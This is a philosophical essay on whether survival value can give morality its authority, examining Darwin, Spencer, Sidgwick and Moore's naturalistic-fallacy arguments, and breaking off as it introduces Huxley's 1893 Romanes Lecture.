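# Deriving moral authority from survival value, from Spencer and Huxley to sociobiology and AI

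## What it would take for survival to give morality its authority

Prescriptive evolutionary ethics is the attempt to justify moral claims with facts about evolution. Its best-known advocates are the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who argued for it in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), and the American biologist Edward O. Wilson, who proposed in 1975 that biologists take over ethics from philosophers for a time. Other writers have used evolution to defend free markets, male-dominated societies, eugenics and mutual aid, and some recent proposals would base the values of AI systems on whatever helped humans survive and cooperate. These people disagree about nearly everything else, but they all start from the idea that some conduct or feeling deserves our allegiance because it helped people, groups or genes survive.

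Allegiance here means more than approval. A norm has moral authority if it has a claim even on someone who would prefer not to follow it. A thief may know that honesty keeps his village going. The difficulty is whether that fact gives him a reason to stop stealing.

### Selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. The peppered moth, for example, has a pale speckled form and a black form, which differ by a single gene. In the nineteenth century, smoke from British industry killed the lichen on tree trunks and darkened the bark. Pale moths stood out, birds ate them, and the black form became common. After the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s, the lichen grew back and the pale form recovered.

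The biologist Michael Majerus measured the later part of this history in a garden near Cambridge. Over six years he released 4,864 moths onto branches at night and recorded which had vanished by four hours after sunrise. He died before he could publish, and Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed his figures in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. They found that a black moth's chance of surviving a day was about 91 per cent of a pale moth's. Over three days that compounds to about 75 per cent (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91), which is enough to explain why the black form fell from 12 per cent of the wild moths nearby in 2001 to about 1 per cent in 2007.

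Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, got a similar result using model moths with paper wings and pastry bodies. They pinned these to lichen-covered trunks in clean woodland and estimated that 64 per cent of the pale models and 43 per cent of the dark ones survived 48 hours. They also ran museum specimens through a model of bird vision, in which pale wings nearly matched lichen and black wings were closer than pale ones to the lightness of bare bark.

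An organism's fitness is its expected success in leaving descendants in a given environment. A black peppered moth was fitter on sooty tree trunks than on clean ones, but the moth itself was no better or worse, so fitness does not measure worth.

Survival value is the contribution that a trait or practice makes to the persistence of something. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal tears out her own sting and dies, but stinging helps the hive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that it also helps the genes behind the behaviour, because the workers in a hive are mostly sisters and are likely to carry copies of the same genes. Someone who praises conduct for its survival value therefore says little until they specify what survives.

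### Causes, reasons and instructions

A 2008 article in *The Economist* began with the question of where morality comes from and ended with the hope that biologists might explain moral behaviour where philosophers had failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the article as an example of the two fields using the same question for different purposes. Biologists want to know what causes moral feeling, while philosophers usually want to know what justifies a moral principle.

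The difference is easier to see outside ethics. A full history of someone's belief that there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000 would mention her evolved brain. But if we ask why she believes it, she will cite the proof that there is a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double, and how well justified her belief is depends on that proof.

Moral feelings raise a further question, which is what they tell us to do. Take the pull that parents feel toward their own children. Selection for helping relatives probably explains a good deal of it. Whether the feeling is justified is a separate matter, and even a father who is certain that it is may not know whether it permits him to hire his son over a better candidate. Evolutionary ethics in the prescriptive sense tries to get from the causes of a feeling to its justification, and from there to instructions. (Some philosophers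 argue in the opposite direction, that an evolved origin undermines moral beliefs.)

### The missing premise

The classic statement of the obstacle to deriving morality's authority from survival predates evolutionary biology. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that every moral system he had met began with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then shifted without notice to statements joined by "ought". He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, and that a writer who introduces it must explain how it could follow from premises of an entirely different kind. Philosophers now usually put this as the rule that premises about only what is the case never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

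Hume gives the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that overtops the parent tree and kills it. Every relation that reason can find in the murder of a parent is present here too, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. Hume thought the wrongness of a murder lies in the disapproval felt by the person who considers it. He therefore gave natural feeling a place in ethics, and a follower of Darwin could accept most of what he wrote about it. But Hume's account doesn't allow anyone to derive an "ought" from facts about nature alone.

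With that in mind, the argument from survival comes out as three lines:

1. People have a certain disposition because it helped their ancestors to survive.
2. Whatever helped survival has a claim on us.
3. So we ought to act on that disposition.

The claim that morality evolved because it aided survival needs evidence, and the evidence is often thin. The capacity for moral judgment may be a by-product of general intelligence, and a model of how altruism could have evolved does not establish that it evolved that way.

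The middle line is the bridge premise, and biology cannot supply it. It is also much too broad as worded above. A taste for fatty food helped our ancestors but harms people who live among fast-food restaurants. Someone who sends money for the health of children in Darfur helps no relative and nobody who could return the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the possibility that her generosity is a misfiring of an old disposition that was advantageous when almost everybody within reach was kin or a likely partner. Hardly anyone would accept that the appetite and the charity both have authority, which follows if past service to survival is what counts, or that neither does, which follows if present service is what counts.

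Defenders therefore have to narrow the premise. They may hold that survival is the highest good, or that it matters as a means to happiness, in which case the authority comes from happiness. Or they may treat long survival as evidence, arguing that a practice that has lasted has probably solved some problem of living together and that we should be slow to drop it. This last version is modest and fairly plausible, but the reason to keep the practice is then that it solves the problem, and that reason disappears once the problem has gone. A writer can also try to do without a premise by defining "good" as "more evolved", which G. E. Moore later attacked as the naturalistic fallacy.

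Most of what matters in any argument that derives moral authority from survival is what survives, what premise turns its survival into a reason, and what conduct follows.

In a letter to Charles Lyell of 4 May 1860, five months after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Darwin described a satirical piece in a Manchester paper, which claimed he had proved "might is right", and therefore that Napoleon was right and so was every cheating tradesman. The *Manchester Guardian* had published the piece shortly after Louis Napoleon's seizure of Savoy, under a headline about rapacity "vindicated by the law of nature". The joke moves from the survival of the stronger state or the sharper shopkeeper to the conclusion that annexation and cheating customers are right. That conclusion depends on the bridge premise that success confers a right, which the newspaper added itself.

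### Darwin on conscience

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. Two years earlier, Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, had denied that selection could explain the moral faculties. Hale, in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, reads Darwin's book as an answer to Wallace.

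The social instincts make an animal enjoy company, sympathise with its companions and help them, though only those of its own group. Hunger and anger are strong while they last and hard to recall afterwards, whereas the social instincts are always present. An animal that can remember will therefore compare a satisfied, now faint appetite with a social impulse it still feels, and will be dissatisfied that it gave in to the appetite. Language lets the group make its expectations known, and habit strengthens obedience to them. In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Darwin illustrates the central step, the comparison made in memory, with the swallow. In autumn the urge to migrate can overcome a mother's attachment to her nestlings, and she leaves them to die. If she could not stop picturing them once the journey was over, he writes, she would feel an agony of remorse.

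"Ought" seemed to Darwin to imply only that a person is aware of a rule of conduct, "however it may have originated". He was willing to say that a pointer ought to point, and he recalled that people must once have urged that an insulted gentleman ought to fight a duel. He also retold a case from Dr Landor, a magistrate in West Australia. An Aboriginal man on Landor's farm had lost his wife to disease and believed he had a duty to her to kill a woman from a distant tribe. Landor threatened him with prison for life if he did. The man stayed for some months, but he grew thin and could not rest or eat. Then he disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife told Landor that he had done the killing. His remorse before the killing was as real as anyone's, so if the force of conscience proved a duty, he would have had a duty to murder.

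Darwin saw that it was hard to explain how selection could produce the social instincts. Within a tribe, a man who would die sooner than betray his comrades often leaves no children, and the bravest men die in greater numbers than others. He thought it unlikely that selection among individuals could make such men more common. Part of his solution was that people love praise, dread blame, and learn that helping others usually brings help in return. The other part was competition between tribes. A tribe with more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members will conquer its rivals and spread, until a tribe with more of these qualities overcomes it. A high standard of morality therefore gives a tribe an immense advantage over other tribes, even though it gives each man little or no advantage over his neighbours.

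The conduct that helps a tribe survive includes a good deal that Darwin deplored. He noted that robbery and murder bring lasting infamy within the tribe but have often brought honour when the victims were outsiders. Anyone who derives morality's authority from tribal survival would have to grant that authority to raiding outsiders as well as to loyalty within the tribe. By Darwin's own account, the sympathies he admired most, for people of all nations and finally for animals, came late, through reason, habit, instruction and example. So he could hardly have praised them on the ground that selection had favoured them.

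The writer John Morley, who reviewed the book, doubted that selection explained even as much as Darwin supposed. In a March 1871 letter to Darwin, excerpted in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature*, he wrote that a community selects the qualities it admires through opinion, law and custom, and that these ideals pass "in the air" from one generation to the next rather than from father to son. To the extent that Morley was right, the first line of the three-line argument is false of much of morality, at least where "survive" refers to biological descent.

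In the passage that caused the most trouble, Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering. Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer and social reformer, protested that this reversed the principles of social duty, and that the triumph of such a theory would mean the end of human virtue. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that a superior bee would "aspire to a milder solution". Darwin answered Sidgwick that humans' own solutions to the same problem include killing infant girls. He replied to Cobbe that she had overlooked that the bees' instincts arose for the good of the community.

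Cobbe's complaint is fair only if Darwin meant that the bee-people would be right to kill their brothers. He wrote that they would think so, which is a reasonable claim about psychology. The example is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to justify morality by its origin, because the bridge premise that makes human loyalty a duty would make fratricide one under different conditions of life. Sidgwick's remark suggests a way out, since a bee that could reason might see past its instincts, but then the justification would come from reason rather than from morality's origin.

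Still, Darwin's reply to Cobbe tends slightly toward defending the instincts, and he went further elsewhere. *The Descent of Man* defines the general good as whatever allows the most individuals to grow up strong and healthy, with their faculties unimpaired, in the circumstances they face. Darwin suggested using this, rather than the general happiness, as "the test of morality". He reasoned that because the social instincts had developed by the same steps in humans and other animals, it would be advisable, "if found practicable", to use one definition for both. This is a reason for consistent terminology, but it does not explain why a large and vigorous population should matter more than a happy one. Darwin immediately added that the definition might need some limitation "on account of political ethics".

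Darwin also set the test aside when the supposed good of the race conflicted with sympathy for the weak. He believed that medicine and poor relief injured the race by allowing the weak to have children, a belief he supported mainly by analogy with livestock breeding. He hoped that the weak would refrain from marrying. But he also held that people could not suppress their sympathy for the helpless without damaging the noblest part of their nature, and that deliberate neglect would be an "overwhelming present evil".

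Of the letters excerpted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin's letter of March 1874 to the American philosopher Francis Ellingwood Abbott comes nearest to treating survival as a source of obligation. Darwin suggested that the lower social animals are under an obligation not to kill one another habitually, since the species could not live in society otherwise. Nobody would call that obligation moral, but he asked whether it would not remain much the same once such an animal began to approve or disapprove of its own conduct. The obligation is conditional on the society's lasting. It gives a reason to anyone who already wants the society to last, but not yet to the thief who does not care.

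## Spencer's Data of Ethics (1879) and the objections of Sidgwick and Moore

Darwin had written about conscience as a naturalist explaining a trait, but Herbert Spencer wanted a code of conduct that could take over from religion. By 1879 he had worked for nearly twenty years on his *System of Synthetic Philosophy*, a series covering biology, psychology and society that was to end with ethics. In *The Data of Ethics*, Spencer explained that he regarded all the earlier parts as preparation for this last one, and that he was publishing the start of it early because he feared his health would fail before he reached it. Moral rules were losing "the authority given by their supposed sacred origin", and he thought few things could be more disastrous than for the old system to decay before a fitter one had developed. He therefore had to show why moral rules should be obeyed as well as how they had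 arisen.

Spencer expected his moral code to be more pleasant than conventional morality, which he compared to a father who frowns at his children's games. He compared his own code to a father who is just as firm about the restraints that matter but approves of everything else.

### What makes conduct "more evolved"

Spencer defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, which excludes purposeless movements such as those of an epileptic in a fit. Most conduct has no moral significance. For example, it usually doesn't matter whether someone walks to a waterfall or along the shore. The choice begins to matter if his companion has never seen the waterfall, and it matters more if the companion is too weak for the longer path or if the detour will make them miss an important appointment. Because moral conduct shades gradually into indifferent conduct, Spencer concludes that understanding it requires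 studying conduct in general, including that of animals.

Spencer ranks animals by how well they adjust acts to ends. An infusorium, a microscopic water creature, swims at random until it bumps into food or something swallows it. A cephalopod such as an octopus darts after fish, explores crevices and hides from its enemies in a cloud of ink. An elephant finds food at a distance, sprays itself to keep cool and warns the herd of danger. Better adjustment generally makes for a longer life, but an oyster can outlive a cuttlefish while doing very little. He therefore measures life by its length multiplied by its "breadth", the amount of activity going on at once, though he never explains how to measure breadth.

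More evolved conduct must also preserve the young and let other creatures do the same. Spencer coined "survival of the fittest", so this last requirement may surprise some readers. He counts a hawk's killing of small birds to feed its brood as imperfectly evolved conduct, because there would be more life in total if each creature could live without stopping the others. By this standard, the conduct of Napoleon in the Manchester satire would also be imperfectly evolved. Conduct can reach its limit only in "permanently peaceful societies", and it is higher still where people help one another.

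Biology alone does not support the conclusion that society should be peaceful. Natural selection, for example, gives hawks no tendency to spare small birds. Spencer reaches this conclusion by ranking states of affairs by the total amount of life in them, and at this stage he has not yet explained why more life is better. He wants to preserve the largest quantity of life, rather than a particular tribe or species.

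### From "more evolved" to "good"

Spencer argues that "good" means well adapted to an end, as when we call a knife good because it cuts or an umbrella good because it keeps off the rain. He thinks people use the word in the same way about conduct. They blame a man who ruins himself by lending to a friend, call a mother good if she looks after her children's bodies and minds, and praise most warmly those who help the sick or defend people under threat. Since more evolved conduct also serves oneself, one's offspring and one's fellows, he concludes that "good" is simply our name for it.

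In February 1880 a review in The Spectator, *Mr. Herbert Spencer's "Data of Ethics"*, called Spencer's use of "good" and "bad" loose and misleading, and suggested trying "right" and "wrong" instead. This is a good test because a knife that cuts well is a good knife, but nobody would call it a right one, and a burglar can be good at burglary without being right to steal. The reviewer thought moral approval brought in something new, which Spencer had disguised as a difference of emphasis.

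Spencer does not rest his whole case on the word "good". In the next few pages he says that calling life-preserving conduct good assumes that life is worth living. A consistent pessimist, who thinks life a misfortune, would have to condemn whatever prolongs it. But Spencer argues that pessimists and optimists share a standard, because both judge life by whether it brings more agreeable than painful feeling. He concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

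Most of Spencer's evidence comes from imagining actions with the opposite effects. He asks whether theft would still be a crime if having his pocket picked filled a man with joy and brightened his prospects, and whether anyone would praise nursing the sick if it always made them worse. He also thinks that rival theories tacitly depend on pleasure. If someone simply intuits that murder is wrong and meets a person who intuits that killing is honourable, Spencer says, he can defend his view only by pointing to the misery that murder causes.

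The full derivation then runs:

1. More evolved conduct produces more life, in length and breadth, for oneself, one's offspring and one's fellows.
2. Life brings more pleasure than pain.
3. Conduct is good or bad according to whether its total effects are pleasant or painful.
4. So more evolved conduct is good.

The bridge premise, line 3, contains no claim about evolution. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held it, and someone who had never heard of natural selection could hold it too. Spencer knew this. He had written to Mill to reject the label "anti-utilitarian", and his only objection to earlier utilitarians was that they relied on observation to learn which acts do harm, when they should have deduced this from the laws of life.

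### Why selection should make living pleasant

Spencer supports line 2 with an argument from his earlier work on psychology, based on natural selection. He defines pleasure as a feeling that a creature tries to bring on and keep, and pain as a feeling that it tries to get rid of. A species that enjoyed what harmed it and disliked what did it good would persist in the harmful acts and soon disappear. The species that survive must therefore be those in which, on average, pleasure accompanies acts that sustain life.

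Spencer adds that every pleasure raises vitality and every pain lowers it. He cites the physiologist Claude Bernard, who diverted a dog's bile duct to watch the flow. The bile ran normally while Bernard petted the dog and stopped when he spoke to it angrily.

Spencer holds that pleasure generally accompanies actions that sustain life, and pain those that harm it. Drunkards and gamblers are obvious exceptions, as are honest people who go without necessities to pay their debts. Spencer attributes these exceptions to a change in how people live. Human feelings developed in small wandering bands that fought their neighbours, but people now live in large settled societies that depend on peaceful trade and still go to war. He thinks hunger and cold remain fairly reliable guides, but that the emotions are temporarily poorly adjusted to these new conditions.

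The core of this is plausible, since animals that enjoyed starving would have left few descendants. But the argument only bears on which acts feel pleasant and which feel painful, while line 2 is about whether the pleasures outweigh the pains. Hunger, cold and fear could drive an animal to eat, shelter and flee all its life, with brief relief as its only pleasure, and it might still survive well. Spencer himself reports that a cod must shed a million eggs for two of its young to reach spawning age. If the fry can feel anything, most have short lives that end badly, yet the species persists.

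### Parental care as a test case

Spencer returns to parents throughout the book, and their case shows what each step of his argument contributes. The cod gives its young no care. Some male fish guard the eggs, birds feed their broods until they can fly and for a while afterwards, and mammals suckle their young and then protect them. Human parents also teach their children for years. By Spencer's measure, conduct is more evolved at each stage because more of the young live to maturity and live more fully. People call such care good. Since parents who disliked their young would have raised fewer of them, we should also expect most parents to enjoy giving it.

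Even the first of these claims is doubtful. If a cod and an elephant each leave two surviving offspring, they have equal fitness. We may judge the elephant's way of doing so to be kinder, but selection plays no part in that judgment.

Spencer's derivation gives more guidance than an appeal to instinct on what a parent should do. Parental love alone could not settle whether a father may hire his son over a better candidate. On Spencer's view, the father must also consider the other candidate's interests, because the highest conduct helps one's offspring without hindering other people. But the reason to be fair comes from the total of everybody's happiness, and the evolutionary history from cod to mammals does not strengthen it.

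He also can't learn from that history where to stop. Spencer says that a parent's self-sacrifice does the family more harm than good beyond a certain point, and people can only guess where that point lies.

### Inherited experience and the end of duty

Spencer believed that people inherit habits their ancestors acquired. He told Mill that generations of experience with the effects of helpful and harmful conduct had modified people's nervous systems, and that parents had passed these modifications on to their children. A modern person therefore has "certain faculties of moral intuition" that seem to owe nothing to her own experience. He thought the sense of space had arisen in the same way. The theory allowed him to reconcile the intuitionists, who held that people are born with moral feelings, with the utilitarians, who held that those feelings come from experience of pleasure and pain. He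 thought both were right, because the feelings were innate but came mostly from the experience of earlier generations.

Spencer argues that the sense of duty combines a sense of authority with a sense of compulsion. People have found that feelings about distant and general results, such as those behind honesty and thrift, usually guide them better than their appetites do, so they have come to regard those feelings as authoritative. The sense of compulsion comes from fear of rulers, gods and neighbours. A person who thinks about the harm a theft would do also tends to think about the punishment, and after enough repetition the thought of the harm alone makes him feel compelled.

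Since the feeling of compulsion is borrowed, Spencer expected it to fade. A boy has to be told to work, but a successful businessman can't be persuaded to stop. Many parents look after their children without any thought of "ought", and a few truly honest men pay what they owe with simple satisfaction and are annoyed if anything prevents them. He forecast that once humanity had fully adapted to social life, moral conduct would come as naturally as eating, and people would feel obliged only on the rare occasions when something tempted them to do wrong.

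This is an odd result for a theory meant to replace the authority of religion. Moral authority matters most for people who would rather not comply. Spencer predicts that such people will eventually almost disappear, but his prediction gives a thief today no reason to stop stealing.

Later biology also undermined Spencer's assumption that acquired habits can be inherited. In the 1880s the German zoologist August Weismann argued that eggs and sperm come from a line of cells that the rest of the body does not alter, so nothing a parent learns can affect them. He cut the tails off several generations of mice, and their young still grew normal tails. The experiment was a poor test of Spencer's view, which was about habits, not injuries, and Spencer disputed Weismann's theory in print in the 1890s. Genetics in the next century supported Weismann. Some chemical marks on DNA do pass from parent to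 offspring in some species, but nobody has found a way for them to transmit what a parent has learned about morality.

Moral intuitions lose the standing that Spencer gave them if habits are not inherited. Our horror of theft would be decent evidence that theft causes misery if we had inherited it from our ancestors' experience of theft. But if selection produced it, we can infer only that people who felt it left more descendants, and Darwin had already observed that tribes often honoured the robbery of outsiders.

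The forecast about duty also fails, or at least is no longer guaranteed. Selection can make a population more honest only if honest people have more surviving children. Teaching can also make it more honest, through the ideals that Morley described as passing "in the air", but each generation has to learn them again and may fail to.

Biologists have also stopped ranking life on a single scale from microscopic infusoria up to Victorian men. Selection often makes organisms simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their gut. Spencer ranked "lower races" of men beneath "higher" ones, citing the quality of their food, clothes and houses and the complexity of their trade and politics. These are differences in what people have learned and built, not evidence that one group has evolved further than another.

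The claim that selection tends to make life-sustaining acts pleasant does not depend on inherited habits and is still roughly true. It needs one correction, because selection favours leaving descendants even when doing so kills the parent, as with Pacific salmon, which die after spawning.

### A code for people who do not exist yet

Spencer expected human nature to become perfectly adapted to society, so he thought ethics should start with "absolute ethics", which describes how a completely adapted person would behave in a completely adapted society. Such behaviour gives pleasure and causes no one pain. His few present-day examples include a healthy mother nursing a healthy baby and a father playing with his son. Nearly everything else people do causes some pain, so it can only be "relatively right", by which he means the least wrong option available. In his view, tedious work is wrong to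 the extent that it is tedious, but a labourer ought to do it if his family would otherwise go hungry. Customers should desert a bad tradesman even though it hurts him, because everyone would suffer if the inferior never bore the consequences of their inferiority. Spencer elsewhere applied the same principle to poor relief.

Spencer defended studying ideal cases first by comparing ethics with mechanics. The theory of the lever begins with a perfectly rigid bar resting on a point, and engineers allow for bending and friction afterwards. Sidgwick, in a passage that Spencer quotes, had objected that moralists want to know what people ought to do in the actual world, just as astronomers want to know how the planets actually move. Spencer replied that Kepler could not have discovered the planets' elliptical orbits unless earlier astronomers had worked out the properties of perfect circles.

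The reply is right about astronomy, but the comparison fails for practical moral decisions. An engineer can measure friction, but Spencer admits that in many ordinary cases nobody can work out even which course is least wrong. A tenant farmer whose landlord may evict him for voting Liberal has a duty to the public and a duty to feed his children, and Spencer offers no method of weighing them. In an earlier book, *Social Statics*, he had written that the moralist deals only with the "straight man" and that a problem involving a crooked one is insoluble, yet most moral problems involve someone who is crooked. The ideal code does not cover police, defaulted debts or threatening landlords, so it is hard to see how one would start from it and correct for them.

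### Sidgwick on preservation and pleasure

Sidgwick, a utilitarian, accepted Spencer's goal of happiness but doubted that biology offered a quicker way to reach it. In *Methods of Ethics*, he quotes the argument about selection and pleasure and asks whether a person who wanted to be as happy as possible could simply aim to stay alive and healthy.

Sidgwick focused on Spencer's words "on the average". A taste for harmful things is a disadvantage to a species, but the species can survive it if it has enough other advantages. As Spencer had conceded, civilised people enjoy unhealthy habits and find the rules of health irksome. Some keen pleasures also neither help nor hinder survival. A rich man's property keeps him fed, clothed and sheltered, so he can develop an intense love of music without affecting how long he lives. Sidgwick knew of no evidence that a cultivated man with many such pleasures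 outlives a man whose days are a dull routine with intervals of rest.

Spencer could answer that he had never recommended mere survival, since he measured life by breadth as well as length. Sidgwick considers two meanings of breadth. If it means intensity, a broader life need not be happier, because people feel intense pain at least as certainly as intense pleasure, and some of the most intense experiences, such as a hard struggle whose outcome is in doubt, are hardly pleasant or painful at all. If it means variety, a varied life is often happier, but too much variety makes a person shallow, and many people get more pleasure from an activity the longer they concentrate on it. The right balance differs from person to person, and each has to find it by experience. Sidgwick also rejects the advice to trust instinct as a store of ancestral experience. He remarks in passing that natural selection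 fosters impulses that preserve the race rather than please the individual. He concludes that there is "no scientific short-cut" to happiness.

The chapter is about one person's happiness, while Spencer was concerned with everyone's. This difference doesn't help him much, because if living longer and more busily need not make each of a thousand people happier, it need not make them happier as a group. For example, selection would keep parents devoted to their children even if the children made them miserable.

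Sidgwick had a more general objection, which he had first made against Darwin's attempt to replace the general happiness with the general good. In *The theory of evolution in its application to practice* (1876), he held that only the utilitarian view gave a satisfactory account of what "good" and "well" meant.

Sidgwick responded to Spencer's book in *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880), arguing that explaining why a morality exists does not necessarily establish its authority. He acknowledged that Spencer considered the morality of his own day defective and one-sided, and hoped to establish the authority of a truer morality of the future. But this makes it even harder to derive authority from origins, because the defective morality evolved too. If having evolved gave a morality authority, the Victorian code would already have it. The future code must therefore get its authority from something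 else, and in Spencer's system the only other candidate is happiness.

### Moore on "more evolved" and "better"

Spencer ends his chapter on the evolution of conduct by saying that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative, which he calls an implication of the evolution hypothesis. Moore, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), replied that Spencer had shown only that such conduct is more evolved. To show that it has ethical sanction, Spencer also needed to prove that more evolved conduct is better, and he seemed not to notice that he hadn't.

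Darwin's theory does not show that the survivors are better, because "survival of the fittest" means only that those fittest to survive will survive. If the earth cooled, natural selection might well replace human beings with a species that we would consider infinitely lower. Moore observed that many people saw the advance of Europeans over the North American Indians as a victory of higher over lower, but he said it consisted in the fact that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

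Moore also denied that evolution, in the sense of progress from lower to higher, is a law of nature. Natural selection is a law, in that certain conditions will produce certain results. The rise of human beings was a historical process that depended on particular conditions, and under other conditions the same law would lead to degeneration or human extinction. Moore thought people were confusing the law with this historical process. They respected the process because they took it for a law of nature, and they would have respected the law much less if they had not thought that it always led upwards.

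Moore was careful about how much of this he attributed to Spencer. He thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a clearer case, and he complained that Spencer's language was too loose to show that he held any one view. In the chapter after the offending sentence, Spencer argues that more evolved conduct is good only if life is pleasant on the whole. There he takes the hedonist view that only pleasure is good in itself. On that view, evolution is at most a sign of where to find pleasure, and a reliable one only if more evolved conduct is always pleasanter. Moore called that generalisation extremely difficult to prove.

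Moore argues that Spencer is inconsistent even as a hedonist. Spencer judges more evolved conduct to be better on two grounds, that it produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain. An invented example shows why these are not enough for a hedonist. Suppose one way of living produces 100 units of life, each with 1 unit of net pleasure, and another produces 20 units of life, each with 10. The total pleasure is 100 units in the first case and 200 in the second, so a hedonist must prefer the second, even though it produces less life. Spencer's two grounds favour the first, so if he keeps to them he must think that quantity of life is valuable apart from the pleasure in it, and he never argues for that.

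Spencer could reply that the second case doesn't arise, because pleasure raises vitality and so the two increase together. He would then need evidence for this, and would again face Sidgwick's example of the rich man, whose extra pleasures add nothing to his lifespan.

### The open-question argument

Moore suspected that Spencer went wrong because he took "good" to mean "more evolved" in some places and "pleasant" in others. This is the mistake he called the naturalistic fallacy, and his case against it comes in the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Moore, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, used as his example the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. With "more evolved" in its place, the argument goes like this:

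1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "more evolved".
2. Then to ask whether more evolved conduct is good is only to ask whether more evolved conduct is more evolved, and anyone who understands the words already knows the answer.
3. But people can understand the question perfectly well and still be in doubt about the answer.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as "more evolved".

Moore argued that whether more evolved conduct is good remains an open question even if all such conduct is in fact good. We understand what it would be to doubt that it is good, and we could not if "good" meant "more evolved". He invited his readers to try the same test with "pleasant" and any other definition. He was confident that the question would stay open every time, and he concluded that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define.

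The argument tests one definition at a time, so it can't rule out a successful definition that nobody has thought of yet. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) points out that the argument becomes more persuasive as more of the leading candidates fail, particularly if they all seem to fail for the same reason.

The American philosopher William Frankena made a more serious charge in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), that Moore begs the question. Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" believes that "pleasure is good" is true by definition. Moore assumes in step 3 that it isn't, which is the point in dispute. Moore's defenders answer that he is reporting how the sentence strikes people, to whom "pleasure is good" doesn't look at all like "a bachelor is an unmarried man".

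But a correct definition can be informative. A child can pick out circles for years before learning that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. If definitions could never be informative, conceptual analysis would be impossible, and Moore did not think it was. "Good" might therefore mean "pleasant" without our having realised it. The usual reply, which W. D. Ross gave in 1930, is that a correct definition stops seeming informative once we have thought it through. The child comes to see that being a circle is nothing more than fitting the definition. But people who have thought about pleasure all their lives, even those who believe that nothing else is good, can still see room to argue about whether it is good.

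That is a fair answer to Frankena as far as the meaning of "good" is concerned. It does not answer an objection that became influential in the 1970s, which accepts Moore's conclusion about meaning but denies that anything follows about goodness itself. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, since people knew what water was for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and could sensibly have wondered whether it was H2O. Yet being water and being H2O are the same property. In the same way, goodness could be the property of being pleasant, or of being more evolved, even though the words differ in meaning and the question seems open. Moore missed this possibility because he did not distinguish a concept from the property it picks out.

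Moore's defenders have tried to show that goodness is unlike water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two of their arguments, including one by Derek Parfit. He argued that the ordinary idea of water has a gap in it, because it is the idea of whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves. Chemists filled the gap when they found that H2O explains this. But the idea of goodness, he argued, has no such gap, because being good does not mean being whatever plays some explanatory role.

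Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what would follow if "good" worked like "water". If some other chemical filled the lakes on a second planet and people there called it "water", they would not contradict us by saying that water isn't H2O, since they would be talking about something else. Similarly, the property behind people's use of "good" might be pleasantness here and quantity of life there. If "good" worked like "water", a visitor from there who called a long, joyless life good would not be disagreeing with a host here who denied it. But they do seem to disagree about the same thing.

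Both arguments rely on an intuition about how the word "good" works, which a naturalist can question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on the open-question argument. Some philosophers still use it, while others think at least one objection refutes it.

### If the replies to Moore succeed

If the comparison with water holds, Moore has no proof that goodness is distinct from every natural property, though he may still be right about meaning. According to *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy*, philosophers agree that his reasoning fails against naturalism in general, but they often uphold the open-question argument against the narrower view that moral words can be translated into words for natural properties. Spencer claimed that "good" is the name we give to more evolved conduct. If he meant this as a claim about the word, he held a version of the narrower view.

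Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thought that Moore's argument exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. A person may define "good" as "more evolved", but then his claim that more evolved conduct is good means only that more evolved conduct is more evolved. If the claim is a discovery, "good" must mean something else. Spencer comes close to this inconsistency when he presents the ethical sanction of peaceful conduct as an implication of evolution.

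A naturalist who relies on the comparison with water must also show that goodness is in fact being more evolved. Chemists established that water is H2O by analysing samples that everyone agreed were water, not by pointing out that the two might be one property. The naturalist likewise needs agreed examples of good conduct and has to show that being more evolved is what they have in common. He must make moral judgments to choose the examples, and he must be willing to give up the theory if it conflicts with enough of those judgments. He could begin by testing it against a parasite that is extremely well adapted to living in children's eyes.

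Moore listed several ways of connecting evolution with ethics that involve no fallacy. People may believe that evolution has on the whole been progress, provided they have an independent way to tell better from worse. They may use evolution as a guide to what is good if they can show that the two go together. Or they may study it to learn what people can achieve and how, as a parent who already wants a child to be happy might learn from biology how much sleep the child needs. Moore thought this last use was genuine, but he noted that writers on evolution and ethics usually claimed more.

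## Huxley's 1893 lecture: ethics against the struggle for existence

Ten years before Moore published *Principia Ethica*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued that evolution gives us no reason to prefer good conduct to bad. This surprised people, because Huxley was Darwin's best-known defender. He made the argument in the second annual Romanes Lecture, on 18 May 1893 in the Sheldonian Theatre at Oxford. His son Leonard recalls in *Life and Letters of Thomas Henry Huxley* (1901) that influenza had weakened his father's voice, and that undergraduates came down from the galleries to hear him.

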